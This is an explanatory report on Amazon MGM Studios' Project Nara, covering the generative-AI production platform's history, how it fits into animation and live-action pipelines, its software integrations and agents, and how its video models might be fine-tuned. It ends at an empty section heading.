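# Project Nara: the AI film and television production platform of Amazon MGM Studios and AWS

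## What is Project Nara, and why did Amazon build it?

Project Nara is a platform for making films and television series with generative AI. Amazon MGM Studios built it on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Artists can generate video, edit it, comment on one another's work and follow a production's progress in one shared workspace. Amazon does not sell Nara, and only Amazon MGM Studios and the film-makers and startups it selects for its GenAI Creators' Fund may use it. The platform was unfinished when the public first heard of it. *Amazon's AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*, a Los Angeles Times newsletter by Masunaga from early June 2026, described it as "still in beta mode", meaning that a chosen group was testing it.

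### Shots, pipelines and video models

Film-makers count their work in shots, which are continuous pieces of footage between two cuts. Most shots last only a few seconds, so a feature film contains hundreds of them and often more than a thousand. Viewers see a series of shots as one event in one place only if the details stay consistent. For example, a scar has to stay on the same cheek, and a cup on the same side of the table.

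A pipeline is the series of steps, and the software for each, that turns a script into finished pictures. In computer animation it starts with a storyboard, a version of the script drawn like a comic strip, which editors time against a rough soundtrack. Designers decide how the characters and places look, and modellers build them in 3D. Riggers add the joints and controls that animators use to pose the characters over time. Lighting artists place the lights, and a computer renders the scene by calculating the colour of every pixel in every frame. Compositors then combine the rendered layers. Editing, sound and dubbing come last.

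Live action replaces much of this with a camera and a set. Before the shoot, artists may make a previs (short for previsualisation), a crude animated version of a scene that helps the director decide where cameras and actors will go. Amazon's *Software Development Engineer, Production and Post Production Technology* (2026), a job advertisement from January, lists nine workflows between the camera and final delivery: dailies (each day's footage, ready for review), editorial, visual effects, sound, conform (swapping the editors' lightweight copies for the full-quality originals), colour, mastering, quality control and delivery, and remote production. Visual effects, or VFX, has several steps of its own. Artists work out how the real camera moved, cut actors out of their backgrounds, build or paint whatever the set lacked, and layer it all into one image.

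A video model skips nearly all of these steps. It generates a new clip from a written description, often combined with still images or existing video. Its developers train it on very large numbers of clips, many with captions, so that it learns which kinds of moving pictures match which kinds of descriptions. Most such models start with random noise and gradually remove it, using the description to guide each step, until a picture remains. Different starting noise produces a different clip from the same description.

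A video model outputs only pixels, with no character rig or lights that an artist can adjust. An animator who dislikes a character's sleeve can reopen the file that contains it and change it. Someone using only a video model has to prompt it again, and may get the right sleeve on a slightly different character. Models that can edit an existing clip reduce this problem, but the artist still has to request the change instead of making it directly.

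### From a staff memo to a closed beta

Nara came out of a management reshuffle. On Thursday 28 August 2025 Mike Hopkins, head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, told staff that Albert Cheng would stop running Prime Video in the United States and move to a new job in AI. *Amazon Prime Video VP Albert Cheng shifts to role with AI content focus* (Walsh, 2025) reported the change the next day. The memo, quoted by IBC, described the job as "leading our investments in new tools for our creative partners". According to TheWrap's *Amazon Consolidates Prime Video Exec Role Into Sports and Advertising*, Hopkins said he was reorganising because managers with a single responsibility each could make decisions faster, and because AI was changing the company's work so quickly. The new division, AI Studios, was therefore led by a television executive rather than a scientist. Cheng had been chief operating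 officer of Amazon Studios and, earlier, a business and digital executive at Disney and ABC.

Sources differ on when the division began. Reuters dated its launch to August 2025. Cheng told Masunaga that it "was started last fall", and Masunaga's count of eight months back from early June gives October. The most likely explanation is that Cheng was appointed in August and had a team to lead by autumn.

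Amazon's recruitment fits that reading. *Amazon’s Next Big Bet*, a newsletter article from around autumn 2025, described two advertisements for designers to work on a creative suite that did not yet have a public name. Amazon called the project "a startup within Amazon" and said it would bring together tasks including storyboarding, character design, animation, scene composition and localisation. It particularly wanted people who had built animation tools. *Amazon’s Next Big Bet* guessed that Amazon was making an animation tool for its own use, and possibly for licensing to other studios. The guess about an in-house animation tool was fairly accurate, but Amazon was also interested in live action. Another of its advertisements, *Principal Product Manager*, sought a "founding" manager to look after live-action and VFX users.

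Cheng gave the first detailed public account in an interview with Reuters, which Interaksyon's *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026) carried in full on 4 February. The team was small, in keeping with Jeff Bezos's rule that two pizzas should feed a team, and consisted mostly of product engineers and scientists. Amazon planned to start a closed beta with industry partners in March and expected to share results by May. Reuters named three people already working with the division: Robert Stromberg, who directed *Maleficent*, with his company Secret City; the actor Kunal Nayyar of *The Big Bang Theory*, with Good Karma Productions; and Colin Brady, a former animator at Pixar and the effects company ILM. None of them was named as a creator of the series that Amazon announced in May, and what they did with the tools remains unknown.

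Amazon also pointed Reuters to *House of David*, a biblical drama whose director, Jon Erwin, had combined AI images with live footage for the second season's battles. That work illustrates the method Amazon had in mind, but it came before the planned beta and was not a test of Nara.

Nara's name became public before the platform did, in a job advertisement that Amazon posted on 10 March 2026, *Lead Support Engineer, AI Studios Engineering* (2026). Amazon wanted one person to handle every support request from Nara's users and to build AI agents that would take over some of that work. Hiring only one person for this suggests that Nara had few users, or that Amazon expected few. A week later, in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), Cheng said the studio was using AI to map scenes before filming and to help with effects afterwards, so crews could see nearly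 final pictures on the day they shot them. The article does not connect this work with Nara, and some of it may have used other tools.

The beta seems to have opened roughly on schedule. According to Masunaga, the testers had eight weeks to make an animated short, and Amazon chose three series from the results. The announcement came on 27 May, so those testers must have started by 1 April, eight weeks earlier. The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform* reports that each of the three teams had five weeks to make a pilot. The figures may cover different pieces of work; otherwise, one of them is wrong.

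Amazon presented Nara on Wednesday 27 May 2026 at AI on the Lot, an annual conference on AI and film-making, at Culver Studios near Los Angeles. Cheng opened the conference, and Amazon MGM Studios and AWS announced the GenAI Creators' Fund and the three animated series, one of which lost its creator two days later. *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects* reports that Cheng also talked about Nara's development and beta period. The audience applauded enthusiastically, but most of them already worked with AI or wanted to.

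### More series for the same money

Cheng has given much the same explanation in each interview for why Amazon wanted such a platform. A worldwide streaming service needs a steady supply of new programmes to keep its subscribers, but each one costs so much that the budget runs out early. High costs also discourage studios from taking chances. "It really is hard to take great risk," Cheng told Reuters. If AI lowers the cost of each series, Amazon can make more of them for the same total, including some it would otherwise have turned down. Cheng has given figures for the saving, but they can only be checked against finished productions.

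This has some support in figures that Amazon published to show its generosity to casts and crews. In a statement on its purchase of the MGM studio, Amazon (2026) counted 133 films for the years 2022 to 2026, at a production cost of $5.22 billion. In the five years before the merger, the two companies had released 122 films for $2.6 billion. Spending doubled while the number of films rose by nine per cent, so the average cost of a film went from about $21 million to about $39 million. Inflation and a preference for bigger pictures may explain a good part of that increase, and the figures cover films, whereas Cheng was talking mainly about series. Still, the increase gives Amazon an obvious reason to look for cheaper methods.

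Cheng also argued that series take too long to make. At the television market NATPE in early 2026, Cheng gave the example of *Fallout*, a large Prime Video series that takes 24 months to produce. Over two years, a series suffers "pretty severe audience attrition" and no longer makes financial sense, Cheng said, according to the trade magazine Broadcast. A faster pipeline would help retain viewers even if it didn't reduce production costs.

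Amazon has other motives that Cheng mentions less. In a job advertisement for a software engineer, Amazon described the division's mission as making Amazon MGM Studios "the definitive leader in AI-enabled content creation". AWS also has an interest in Nara because it sells computing to other film-makers. When Amazon presented Nara, Samira Bakhtiar, who runs the AWS business for media, games and sports, said the project "illustrates how AWS can help filmmakers of all kinds". Most of those film-makers cannot use Nara, but they can rent the cloud it runs on, and a working studio platform is a good advertisement for that cloud.

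### "AI will not do what you want it to do"

Amazon built Nara even though video models were already on sale, and Nara itself uses some from other companies. Cheng's explanation is that the existing models are hard to control. In The Decoder, Cheng says one of the complaints Amazon hears most from creators is that "AI will not do what you want it to do." According to Cheng, the makers of today's generators built them for social media, and Amazon is turning them into tools the industry can use.

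Casual users and directors judge a generated clip differently. Someone making a clip for a social feed types a sentence, looks at four results and posts the best one. If the sentence didn't specify the colour of a jacket, almost any colour will do, because no other shot has to match it. A director has already made most of the choices. The jacket has to be brown because it was brown in the previous shot, the actor has to enter from the left, and after the first review the producer wants the same shot with a slower camera and nothing else changed. A model that produces a beautiful but different clip has failed. Cheng told Reuters that "the last mile" between consumer AI products and the fine control a director needs includes keeping characters consistent from shot to shot and connecting the models to the software that professionals already use.

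This description of the problem is convincing and follows from how video models work. It is a weaker reason for a studio to build its own platform, because the companies that make the models are working on the same problem. *Amazon’s Next Big Bet* named Runway, OpenAI, Luma and Google as firms that would not be satisfied until their artificial people looked the same from scene to scene. If they succeed, Nara loses part of its purpose. It would still have its connections to studio software and its record of a production's decisions, and Amazon may well be betting that these are the parts worth owning.

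### Where the information comes from

Almost all public information about Nara comes from Amazon. The fullest official description is the press release of 27 May, which lists the platform's features and the rule about who may use it. TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators' Fund* reproduces most of the release, and other reports of the day, such as TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders*, repeat much of it. The interviews add Cheng's reasons and a few dates but little independent checking, since the reporters were asking the head of the division about its own product.

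The job advertisements are in some ways a better source than the press release. Amazon filled them with promises of "unprecedented speed and scale" to attract engineers, but it also had to describe the work. They include names missing from the release, such as CreativeFlux, which Amazon described to applicants as the machine-learning platform underneath Nara. They also show where the work was incomplete. According to the release, Nara "supports both animation and live-action production workflows", yet Amazon advertised for a senior manager who would be accountable for whether the live-action and VFX capabilities "ship on time". Both can be true if some live-action features existed and others did not, and it may matter that all three of the first series were animated. Several of the advertisements circulate on job boards as undated copies, which makes the order of events hard to establish.

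Amazon has not published a technical paper on Nara or released a public demo. Outsiders can watch work made on the platform and hear from people who used it, but they cannot compare Nara with an ordinary video model on the same shot.

No Amazon statement about Nara from July to early December 2026 has come to light, though the company may have made one. It did talk publicly about AI in that period. In September Kelly Day, who heads Prime Video's international business, told a London audience that AI was the next shift and "the biggest yet", according to Priestley (2026), in *Prime Video exec sets out vision for AI in the creative industries*. By late October Prime Video was streaming *Castle Walls*, a two-part Turkish melodrama with largely AI-made pictures. Barmack (2026), in *Amazon Has TV’s First Fully AI-Made Series. There’s No Going Back*, credits it to the production company Ay Yapım,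 which does not indicate a link to Nara. AWS held re:Invent, its yearly conference, in the first week of December. Nara runs on AWS's cloud, so the conference was the natural place to show it, but the launches at the top of Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, are a chip, an open-weight AI model and changes to AWS's services for partners and developers.

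## How does it fit into the way a studio makes a film or series?

Amazon designed Nara to work alongside a studio's existing software. Storyboard artists, animators and compositors would keep using the programs they know, while Nara would hold the video models, comments and schedule, and move files between those programs. In a July 2026 advertisement for an engineering manager, Amazon described Nara as a single environment for "ideation, asset generation, pipeline orchestration, and project management". An asset is any reusable piece of a production, such as a character model or a painted background. Pipeline orchestration presumably means starting each step with the right files once the previous step has finished.

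The crew of *House of David* moved material between AI tools by hand. According to the entertainment site mxdwn, they used an image generator (Midjourney), two programs that sharpen and enlarge images (Magnific and Topaz) and two video models (Runway and Kling), along with the usual effects software. Jon Erwin said professional use depends on "how you stack tools together". By the second season, the team was using 30 tools, and the number of shots with AI-generated material had risen from about 70 to 400, the Miami Herald reports. Each time a shot moves between tools, someone has to export the file, upload it elsewhere and keep track of which version the director liked, which is a lot of work across 400 shots.

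Amazon had already run a production in the cloud before generative video worked well. FuzzyPixel, a creative team inside AWS, made the animated short *Picchu* in nine months with 23 people in six countries, according to the Blender Conference programme. They used Blender and other ordinary software on rented machines. Project Nara adds AI models and agents to this older idea of a shared workspace.

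### Generating, editing, reviewing, tracking

Generated video can be used at almost any step before compositing. Early on, a rough clip can stand in for a storyboard panel or a previs scene. Later, a clip can become the final picture, replacing lighting, rendering and much of the animation. Semafor describes a version of this in which artists build a scene and a model makes it look realistic, estimating the physics from the footage it was trained on instead of calculating them. Without Nara, artists would animate the scene in Maya or Blender and send it to a render farm, a bank of computers that draws the frames, or they would upload their pictures to a video model's website, as the *House of David* crew presumably did.

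It is less clear what Amazon means by saying that teams can "make edits". This may mean cutting shots together, which most Hollywood editors do in Avid Media Composer and some in Adobe's Premiere Pro, or changing what is inside a clip. The job advertisements suggest both. One from March 2026 lists editorial among the kinds of work Amazon's AI suite should unite, and describes a product manager testing "video-to-video transforms", which turn an existing clip into an altered one. Another, on Amazon's recruitment site, describes a designer trying out a "shot-to-scene flow" with a showrunner, which sounds like assembling shots into a scene. Neither advertisement uses the name Nara. No list of connected software includes Avid, so an editor who works in it would probably still have to export finished clips from Nara and cut them in Avid.

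A director or supervisor gives feedback at a daily or weekly review, after watching the newest version of each shot. Many crews already do this online, in services such as Adobe's Frame.io, by pinning comments to particular frames. AI makes the record-keeping harder, because generating a shot again can change anything in it. To return to an earlier version, the crew needs the saved clip. To build on that version, they also need the prompt, the reference pictures, the random starting noise and the exact model that produced it. The March advertisement lists "model/version traceability", which would cover at least the model. Nara's provenance tracking would use the same records.

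A season of animation can contain thousands of shots, and production coordinators track the status of each one at every step, usually in a spreadsheet or a database such as Autodesk's Flow Production Tracking, formerly ShotGrid. Generated shots would have fewer steps to track, since animation, lighting and rendering may arrive together as one clip, but somebody still has to approve them. VFX Voice's *Expanding the VFX Playbook for Ted Season 2* describes how an AI-generated element in the comedy series, which Amazon did not make, went through compositing, several rounds of approval and colour correction like any other effect. Amazon seems to expect the same. Its advertisement for a programme manager described checking with a visual effects supervisor that a new feature met the supervisor's "approval workflow requirements" before the feature shipped.

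### What could pass between Maya and a model

The press release names Maya, Blender, Nuke, Unreal Engine and the Adobe Suite. Amazon gave software engineers a different list: Adobe Animate, After Effects, Maya and Storyboard Pro. That list leans towards cartoons, which fits the first three series.

A video model takes text, pictures and video. It usually cannot open a Maya file, so a connection has to convert the artist's scene into a form the model accepts. A mask is a black-and-white picture that marks which pixels belong to an object. A depth map is a grey picture whose shades record how far everything is from the camera. A camera path lists the camera's position and direction in each frame, and a mesh is the net of small polygons that forms the surface of a 3D object. Amazon has not published what its connections carry, so the last two columns of the table are inferred from what the programs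 can export and what current models can take in or produce.

| Program | What artists do in it | What it could send to a model | What could come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storyboard Pro | Draw storyboards and time them to sound | Panels, shot lengths, rough camera moves | Coloured or redrawn panels |
| Maya, Blender | Build, rig and animate 3D characters and sets | Grey preview video, depth maps, masks, camera paths | Video in the final style, rough meshes |
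| Unreal Engine | Render 3D scenes instantly, for previs and on-set screens | Preview video, depth maps, lighting | Backdrops, surface textures |
| Adobe Animate | Animate flat, drawn characters | Key drawings on separate layers | The drawings in between |
| Adobe Photoshop | Paint designs, backgrounds and repairs | Character designs, corrected frames | Variations on a design or background |
| After Effects, Nuke | Combine layers into one picture; Nuke is the usual choice for film effects | Camera footage, masks, depth maps | Generated elements, cleaner masks |

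Artists have already sent material from their own software to a model. Creative Bloq's *From Pixar to DeepMind* describes a short film made at Google DeepMind in which the generated picture flickered. An artist and a researcher exported masks from Maya and used them to hold the character's face steady, while keeping the painterly flicker the artist wanted in the hair and background.

Amazon had a harder time with a film of its own, the animated short *Flicker*. *How Animated Short Flicker Came to Life*, which Amazon published in September 2026, is the closest thing to a public account of how the company works with these tools. It does not use the name Nara, but it describes a workspace with the same five software connections and credits the film with having "helped define a service". FuzzyPixel painted key art by hand and built the characters, props and sets in 3D. The team planned to tune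 AI models on the paintings and steer them with the 3D scenes, and expected finished pictures quickly. Instead, the output drifted at random, and the crew spent more and more time cleaning it up. Seungbae Bang, an Amazon scientist, then found a way to match the settings of a character's rig with the model's output, which gave the artists more precise control over poses. Amazon reports that the drift fell significantly, but it gives no figure and does not explain the method.

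Returning something the artist can edit is harder, because a video clip contains no joints or polygons, so a program has to reconstruct them. Autodesk sells a program, Flow Studio, that turns live-action video into 3D animation artists can edit, according to its marketing page *AI Animation*. Amazon has not claimed that Nara can do this. If Nara only returns video, an animator who dislikes a gesture must change the original scene and generate the shot again.

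It is also unclear how many of the connections work. The May press release describes them in the present tense, and the July advertisement mentions "deep integrations". But in September Amazon wrote that the suite "will connect" to Maya, Blender and the others. In a machine-learning job advertisement from about the same time, Amazon sought help with the connections "where models are surfaced to creators". This suggests that artists would use the models from within their own programs, and shows that engineers were still building at least some of the connections. Most likely, a few worked by the autumn and the rest were still planned.

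### Production agents

An AI agent is usually a language model that can operate other software. It receives a goal, runs a program, checks the result and chooses the next step. On a production, an agent might read a script page, find the approved designs for each character, write the prompts, send them to a video model and file the results under the right shot number. These duties are guesses, since Amazon has not shown any of Nara's production agents at work. The support agents mentioned in its March advertisement for a support engineer are separate, and are meant to answer users' requests for help.

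Amazon claims that the agents "carry full creative context across titles". Creative context would include the script, the character designs, the director's notes and the shots already approved. A language model does not retain this information between sessions, so developers usually store it in a database and copy the relevant parts into the model's input each time. An agent asked for a new shot of a character would then get the note from three weeks ago that the character never smiles with an open mouth. This would spare artists a lot of repetition, but it depends on people recording their decisions and on the agent finding the right one among thousands.

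The phrase "across titles" is odd. A second season or a spin-off can reuse designs and notes from the original, but a story about a cupcake's sleepover and one about a band of space-travelling musicians have little creative context in common, and their separate owners may not want to share any. Teams on unrelated shows can still usefully share methods, such as which model handled rain well or which settings kept a line drawing crisp.

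An advertisement that circulated in August sought a knowledge management lead for Amazon's AI Studios, who would catalogue experiments, tool evaluations and working methods from every production and turn them into guides for the next one. The catalogue would also feed an "intelligent knowledge layer", which is probably what the agents use, though the advertisement mentions neither agents nor Nara. The press release in May had listed "compounding intelligence" as a feature of Nara, saying it makes each production faster than the last. That feature can't have been well developed in May, since three months later the company was looking for somebody to build the system for gathering the lessons.

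### Why a lens setting matters six months later

The press release also lists a "camera-to-cloud data bridge preserving on-set data end-to-end", but Amazon has published nothing more about it. In the film industry, "camera-to-cloud" means sending footage from the camera to online storage during the shoot instead of transporting it on hard disks. "On-set data" refers to facts about each take that the picture does not directly show.

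Suppose a crew films an actor on a harbour wall and artists later have to add a ship behind her. The artists need the lens's focal length to work out how large the ship should look at a given distance, and the focus distance and aperture to work out how blurred it should be. Most lenses slightly bend straight lines near the edges of the frame, so a mast there has to bend by the same amount. If the camera moved, the ship must shift in the frame to match. Crews often photograph a mirrored ball or the whole surroundings on set so that artists can later light the ship with the sun in the right place.

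On many productions, someone records these details by hand, and the notes get separated from the footage as it moves between companies. Artists then have to work out the numbers again from the picture, which is slow and introduces some error. A bridge that kept the data attached to each take would save that work with or without AI. The benefit for generated pictures is probably indirect, because most video models accept a description such as "wide lens" but cannot match an exact lens and camera move from numbers alone. An artist could use the recorded data to place a rough ship in Maya, render it as a guide, and use a model to add the detail.

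Such a bridge might also connect to other Amazon systems. One is Studio in the Cloud, a separate programme to move Amazon's nine production and post-production workflows onto AWS, starting with the arrival of the original camera footage. Another is Stage 15 in Culver City, where actors perform in front of an LED wall showing a backdrop that Amazon generates in Unreal Engine. Such stages normally track the camera so that the backdrop's perspective changes as the camera moves, which means the camera's path is already on a computer by the end of the take. Amazon has not publicly connected either system to Nara.

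### Copilots and the "digital second unit"

In live action, much of the expensive labour goes into preparing footage so that artists can add to it. To put a new sky behind an actor, someone has to separate the actor from the old sky, sometimes by tracing the outline frame by frame (rotoscoping). Amazon advertised for a scientist on a Prime Video research team to improve models that estimate depth, identify which pixels belong to which object, and find soft edges such as hair, for use in previs, compositing and effects. The advertisement does not mention Nara, but these would be natural tasks for the "Live Action/VFX copilots" that Amazon told Nara's engineers it was building, if "copilot" has its usual meaning of an assistant inside a program that does part of a task and leaves the user in charge.

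"Digital second unit" appears among the programme manager's duties, also without a definition. On an ordinary production, the second unit is a smaller crew that films shots that don't need the director or the leading actors, such as landscapes, a car driving past, a hand turning a key, or parts of a battle. A digital second unit would presumably generate these shots. They suit a video model well because most are short, nobody speaks in them, and viewers will not notice small differences between one hillside and the next. The battle scenes and crowds of thousands in *House of David* were shots of this kind.

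Amazon also wanted AI images good enough for the finished film. In *Creative Executive, AI Studio*, a job advertisement for the division's live-action team, it seeks people who can take generative projects to "final pixel", the trade's term for images that need no further work. They would work with directors and effects supervisors to fit AI assets into the final image. By July Amazon was telling applicants that live-action productions "run on Nara today". It didn't name the productions, which may be using Nara for previs or a few effects rather than whole scenes.

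### One shot, from storyboard to approval

Amazon has published no walkthrough of Nara, so this example is invented and assumes that all the advertised functions work. In it, a hen in a yellow raincoat runs for a bus, slips in a puddle and lands sitting down.

The storyboard artist draws three panels in Storyboard Pro, and the editor times them against a rough soundtrack. The shot will last three and a half seconds, or 84 frames. A model could draft the panels instead. AWS's *Build character consistent storyboards using Amazon Nova in Amazon Bedrock* describes how engineers tuned an image model on frames of the two main characters from *Picchu* so that it could produce storyboard ideas for a sequel. In this shot, though, the director wants the hen to fall in a particular way, so the artist draws it.

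The designers have already designed the hen, and a modeller and a rigger have built her in Maya. An animator now poses her at the important moments, places a low camera and leaves everything grey. The connection exports a preview video, a depth map and two masks, one for the hen and one for the raincoat. A production agent adds the approved design, the last frame of the previous shot and the director's note that the scene takes place at dusk. It sends all of this to a video model, which returns four versions.

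In a conventional pipeline, animators would now refine the movement, and other artists would light the scene, simulate the splash and wait for the render. Here the supervisor sees a nearly finished picture the same afternoon. Two versions are useless because the hen slides out of her pose, and the third is dull. The fourth has a lovely splash, but from frame 51 the raincoat has three buttons instead of four. The supervisor pins a comment to that frame, and the shot goes back on the list as needing a fix.

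The artist first tries to regenerate only the area inside the raincoat mask. This brings the button back but turns the yellow slightly green. After another attempt the artist gives up, paints the button onto one frame in Photoshop and uses Nuke to make it follow the coat through the remaining frames. A compositor adds rain in front of the hen and matches the colours to the neighbouring shots. The editor puts the new version into the episode and finds that the fall is funnier with six frames cut. The director watches it in context and approves it at 78 frames. Nara marks the shot as finished and stores the drawings, the Maya scene, the prompts, the rejected versions and the painted button with it, so that the team can reuse them if the raincoat appears again in episode four.

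## Which AI models does it run, and how does it choose among them?

Amazon has not named any of the video models inside Nara. The press release that TV Technology reproduced mentions only "best-in-class third-party video models" and "a proprietary model portfolio trained on Amazon MGM Studios' existing IP". IP (intellectual property) presumably means the films, series and characters that the studio owns.

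Some coverage doesn't distinguish Amazon's own models from the outside ones. According to *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*, Nara itself "was trained on" the studio's IP, but Amazon made that claim only about its own models. Nara is a platform, and much of it, such as the review tools and the connection to Maya, is ordinary software that isn't trained. The outside models learned from data their developers collected, so they carry legal risks that Amazon's ownership of its films doesn't remove.

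### Outside models

Three names come up in connection with Nara: Kling, Luma and fal. None is confirmed.

A news aggregator says The Hollywood Reporter reported that Nara uses Kling, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, but the original article has not been found. The crew of *House of David* did use Kling, as Screen Daily also reported in an article that Kling sponsored, but that was before Nara's beta.

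In the press release, Samira Bakhtiar of AWS named Luma and fal as AWS partners in a sentence about the wider "ecosystem" the company is building, but did not say that Nara runs their models. Luma develops video models. The startup fal hosts models from many developers and lets customers call them in the same way, which would be convenient for a platform like Nara. It is reasonable to guess that Amazon uses one or both, but AWS has many partners, so the partnerships alone are weak evidence.

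Nara could run an outside model in two ways. With a closed model such as Kling, it would send the artist's prompt and pictures to the developer's servers and pay for the clip they returned. Amazon would never hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model draws. Other developers publish their weights, so Amazon could run one of their models on its own machines, keep unreleased footage inside the company and train the model further. It would then be hard to say which group the model belonged to, because a downloaded model with some extra training on MGM films would also fit the phrase "trained on Amazon MGM Studios' existing IP".

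Nara is hard to judge without the names of the models that generate its final images. If Kling generates most of them, any animator with a subscription can get much of the same quality, and Amazon's contribution is the workspace around the model. If Amazon's own models generate them, Amazon has an image generator that its rivals cannot buy.

### Genies and CreativeFlux

In its job advertisements for software engineers, Amazon said it was building "proprietary AI models (Genies) for animation" but gave no further details. The plural suggests several models, perhaps one for each task or drawing style. The Genies have no known connection with Genie, Google DeepMind's series of models that generate explorable worlds.

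Another advertisement, for a lead scientist at Prime Video, gives a better idea of what Amazon's researchers work on, although it mentions neither Nara nor the Genies. Amazon wanted someone to develop models that generate images, video, 3D characters and vector graphics, with control over motion and the camera. A vector file stores a drawing as lines and curves instead of pixels, so an animator can still move a line after the computer has drawn it. Adobe Animate works with vector drawings, so a video model that returns only pixels is of limited use to someone working in it. It is unknown whether the Genies can produce vector drawings, but the need for them would be a good reason for Amazon to train its own models.

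These models run on CreativeFlux, which handles both training and inference, the stage at which a finished model responds to artists' requests. In July, Amazon described it as "multi-tenant", meaning that several teams share it, and wrote that it trains and serves the "reasoning and generation models" behind Nara's agent and creative tools. So the production agents may also depend on models that Amazon trained or adjusted itself. CreativeFlux was still new, as Amazon was looking for a founding manager and expected more model teams to join.

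It runs on two AWS products that anyone can rent. EKS, Amazon's service for running the open-source system Kubernetes, spreads programs over many machines and restarts the ones that fail. SageMaker is used to build and train models. A big training job needs many graphics processors at once, so Amazon asked its machine-learning engineers for "gang scheduling", which holds a job back until all its processors are free. The engineers would also manage checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model saved at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste a week's work. On a typical day, they might also expand a video model's inference capacity to meet a production deadline.

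The same engineers have to build automated tests that catch anything a new version of a model does worse than the old one, before artists get it. People review the results "where needed". Amazon hasn't disclosed the tests, the pass mark or who the reviewers are. Presumably the engineers run both versions on the same shots and compare them. Checking is especially important because the engineers also make models faster by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely and can reduce picture quality. Halfway through a season, a director may prefer the old model even if the new one is better, because the old one keeps the lead character's appearance consistent.

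### Fine-tuning on a studio's own films

"Trained on" can mean that Amazon built a model from scratch or that it further trained (fine-tuned) an existing one. The job advertisements suggest at least some fine-tuning. Amazon expected Nara's programme manager to work with scientists on "model fine-tuning plans", and in November 2025 it listed "custom model fine-tuning" as a preferred skill for its live-action creative executives.

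*New Amazon Nova image and video generating models*, from Amazon Science, explains how Amazon trained two of its earlier generators, Nova Canvas for images and Nova Reel for video. One program compresses each picture or clip into visual tokens, which are small blocks of numbers, and another turns its caption into text tokens. The training software adds noise to the visual tokens, and the model predicts that noise using the caption. After each attempt, the software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The first phase, pretraining, makes the model good at generic tasks. Fine-tuning then improves picture quality and how well the picture matches the text, especially for the subjects that matter most to the developer.

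A studio that fine-tunes a model on its own work will probably spend most of its effort preparing the footage. To teach a model what the hen in the yellow raincoat looks like, staff would cut her earlier episodes into shots and remove credits, subtitles and duplicates. They would caption every clip, using the same invented name for her each time so that the model connects the name with her appearance. The captions should also mention whatever is not part of her, because if it rains in every clip and no caption mentions rain, the model may treat rain as one of her features. Staff would then keep some clips back, train on the rest, and test the model on scenes that appear in neither set, where a model that has only memorised the episodes will fail.

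AWS tuned the image model Nova Canvas on frames from *Picchu*. The engineers had already tried writing better prompts, and AWS concluded that professional consistency "often requires adapting the underlying model itself".

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory and leaves the studio with a complete new copy for each show. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced for language models in 2021. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by one or more matrices, which are grids of weights. Call one of these grids W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, so that the layer uses

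W + BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and d columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Their product BA is the same size as W, but training only has to adjust the numbers in B and A. B starts out as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be.

Wan2.1, a video model whose weights Alibaba has published, is an example of how much this saves. Its largest version has 14 billion weights, and a typical square matrix in it has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26,214,400 weights. With a rank of 16, B and A contain 81,920 numbers each, so training adjusts 163,840 numbers for that matrix, about 0.6 per cent as many. Doing this for 160 matrices, four in each of the model's 40 blocks, takes about 26 million numbers, the same as a single full matrix. At two bytes per number, they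 fit in a 52-megabyte file, while the whole model takes up 28 gigabytes. A studio could keep one such file for each character it owns and load the right one for each shot.

The Turkish television company Ay Yapım, which later made *Castle Walls*, has tried this method on this model. In *Fine-Tuning Open Video Generators for Cinematic Scene Synthesis*, Çatay and Bin Vedat (2025) describe adding LoRA to the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and training on a small set of short clips from *El Turco*, the company's historical television film. The tuned model produced keyframes with consistent costumes, lighting and colour, then extended them into video at 720p, a lower resolution than ordinary HD television. Picture quality and stability improved over the untuned model on several standard measures, and a small study with experts supported the result, but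 a broadcaster would want a comparison with real footage.

Amazon has bought two AI-made productions from Ay Yapım. One is *Castle Walls*, and the other, Barmack reports, is a film spun off from the crime series *Çukur*. No public evidence shows that Ay Yapım used its LoRA method on either production, or that Amazon uses LoRA in Nara. But Amazon did ask for experience with "parameter efficient training", a family of methods that includes LoRA, in its scientist advertisement.

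### Is one studio's catalogue enough?

Before Amazon announced Nara, Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, tried to get its own AI model. In September 2024 it agreed with Runway, a New York developer of video models, to build one trained on Lionsgate's library of more than 20,000 film and television titles.

The idea appealed to other studios too. In Variety VIP+'s *Fine-Tuning AI Video Models Getting Early Interest From Film & TV Studios*, Pinar Demirdag, whose company Cuebric lets studios fine-tune image models, said, "What studios want is privacy, quality and control." Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, expected film-makers to use a customised version of its Gen-3 model on new productions, but couldn't say what kind. Lionsgate's vice-chairman, Michael Burns, later talked of ordering an anime version of an existing film and getting it in three hours.

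A year after the deal, TheWrap reported that the project had run into difficulties. An unnamed person familiar with the work said Lionsgate's catalogue was too small to create a model, and that even Disney's would be too small. Lionsgate said it was pleased with the partnership.

The anonymous claim is plausible if it refers to training a model from scratch. If the 20,000 titles average an hour each, they contain about 7 million ten-second clips. Meta trained its Movie Gen video model in 2024 on roughly 100 million videos and a billion images. Many of the film clips would also be similar, since a two-hour drama may spend forty minutes on the same two actors in the same room. When Amazon bought MGM in 2022, it counted more than 4,000 films and 17,000 television episodes in the studio's library. That is probably about as many hours as Lionsgate has, so Amazon would face the same problem.

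Such a library is more than large enough for fine-tuning, since Ay Yapım got a measurable improvement from clips of a single television film. But it may not contain the right material. The Rocky and James Bond films could help a model with lighting or camera movement, but not with how a cupcake character should walk. For the first three series, the most useful training material would have been new drawings of their characters, which are not "existing IP" from MGM's library. Even the right material may not be enough, since the models for *Flicker* drifted although the crew had tuned them on art made for that film.

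### After Nova Reel and Canvas

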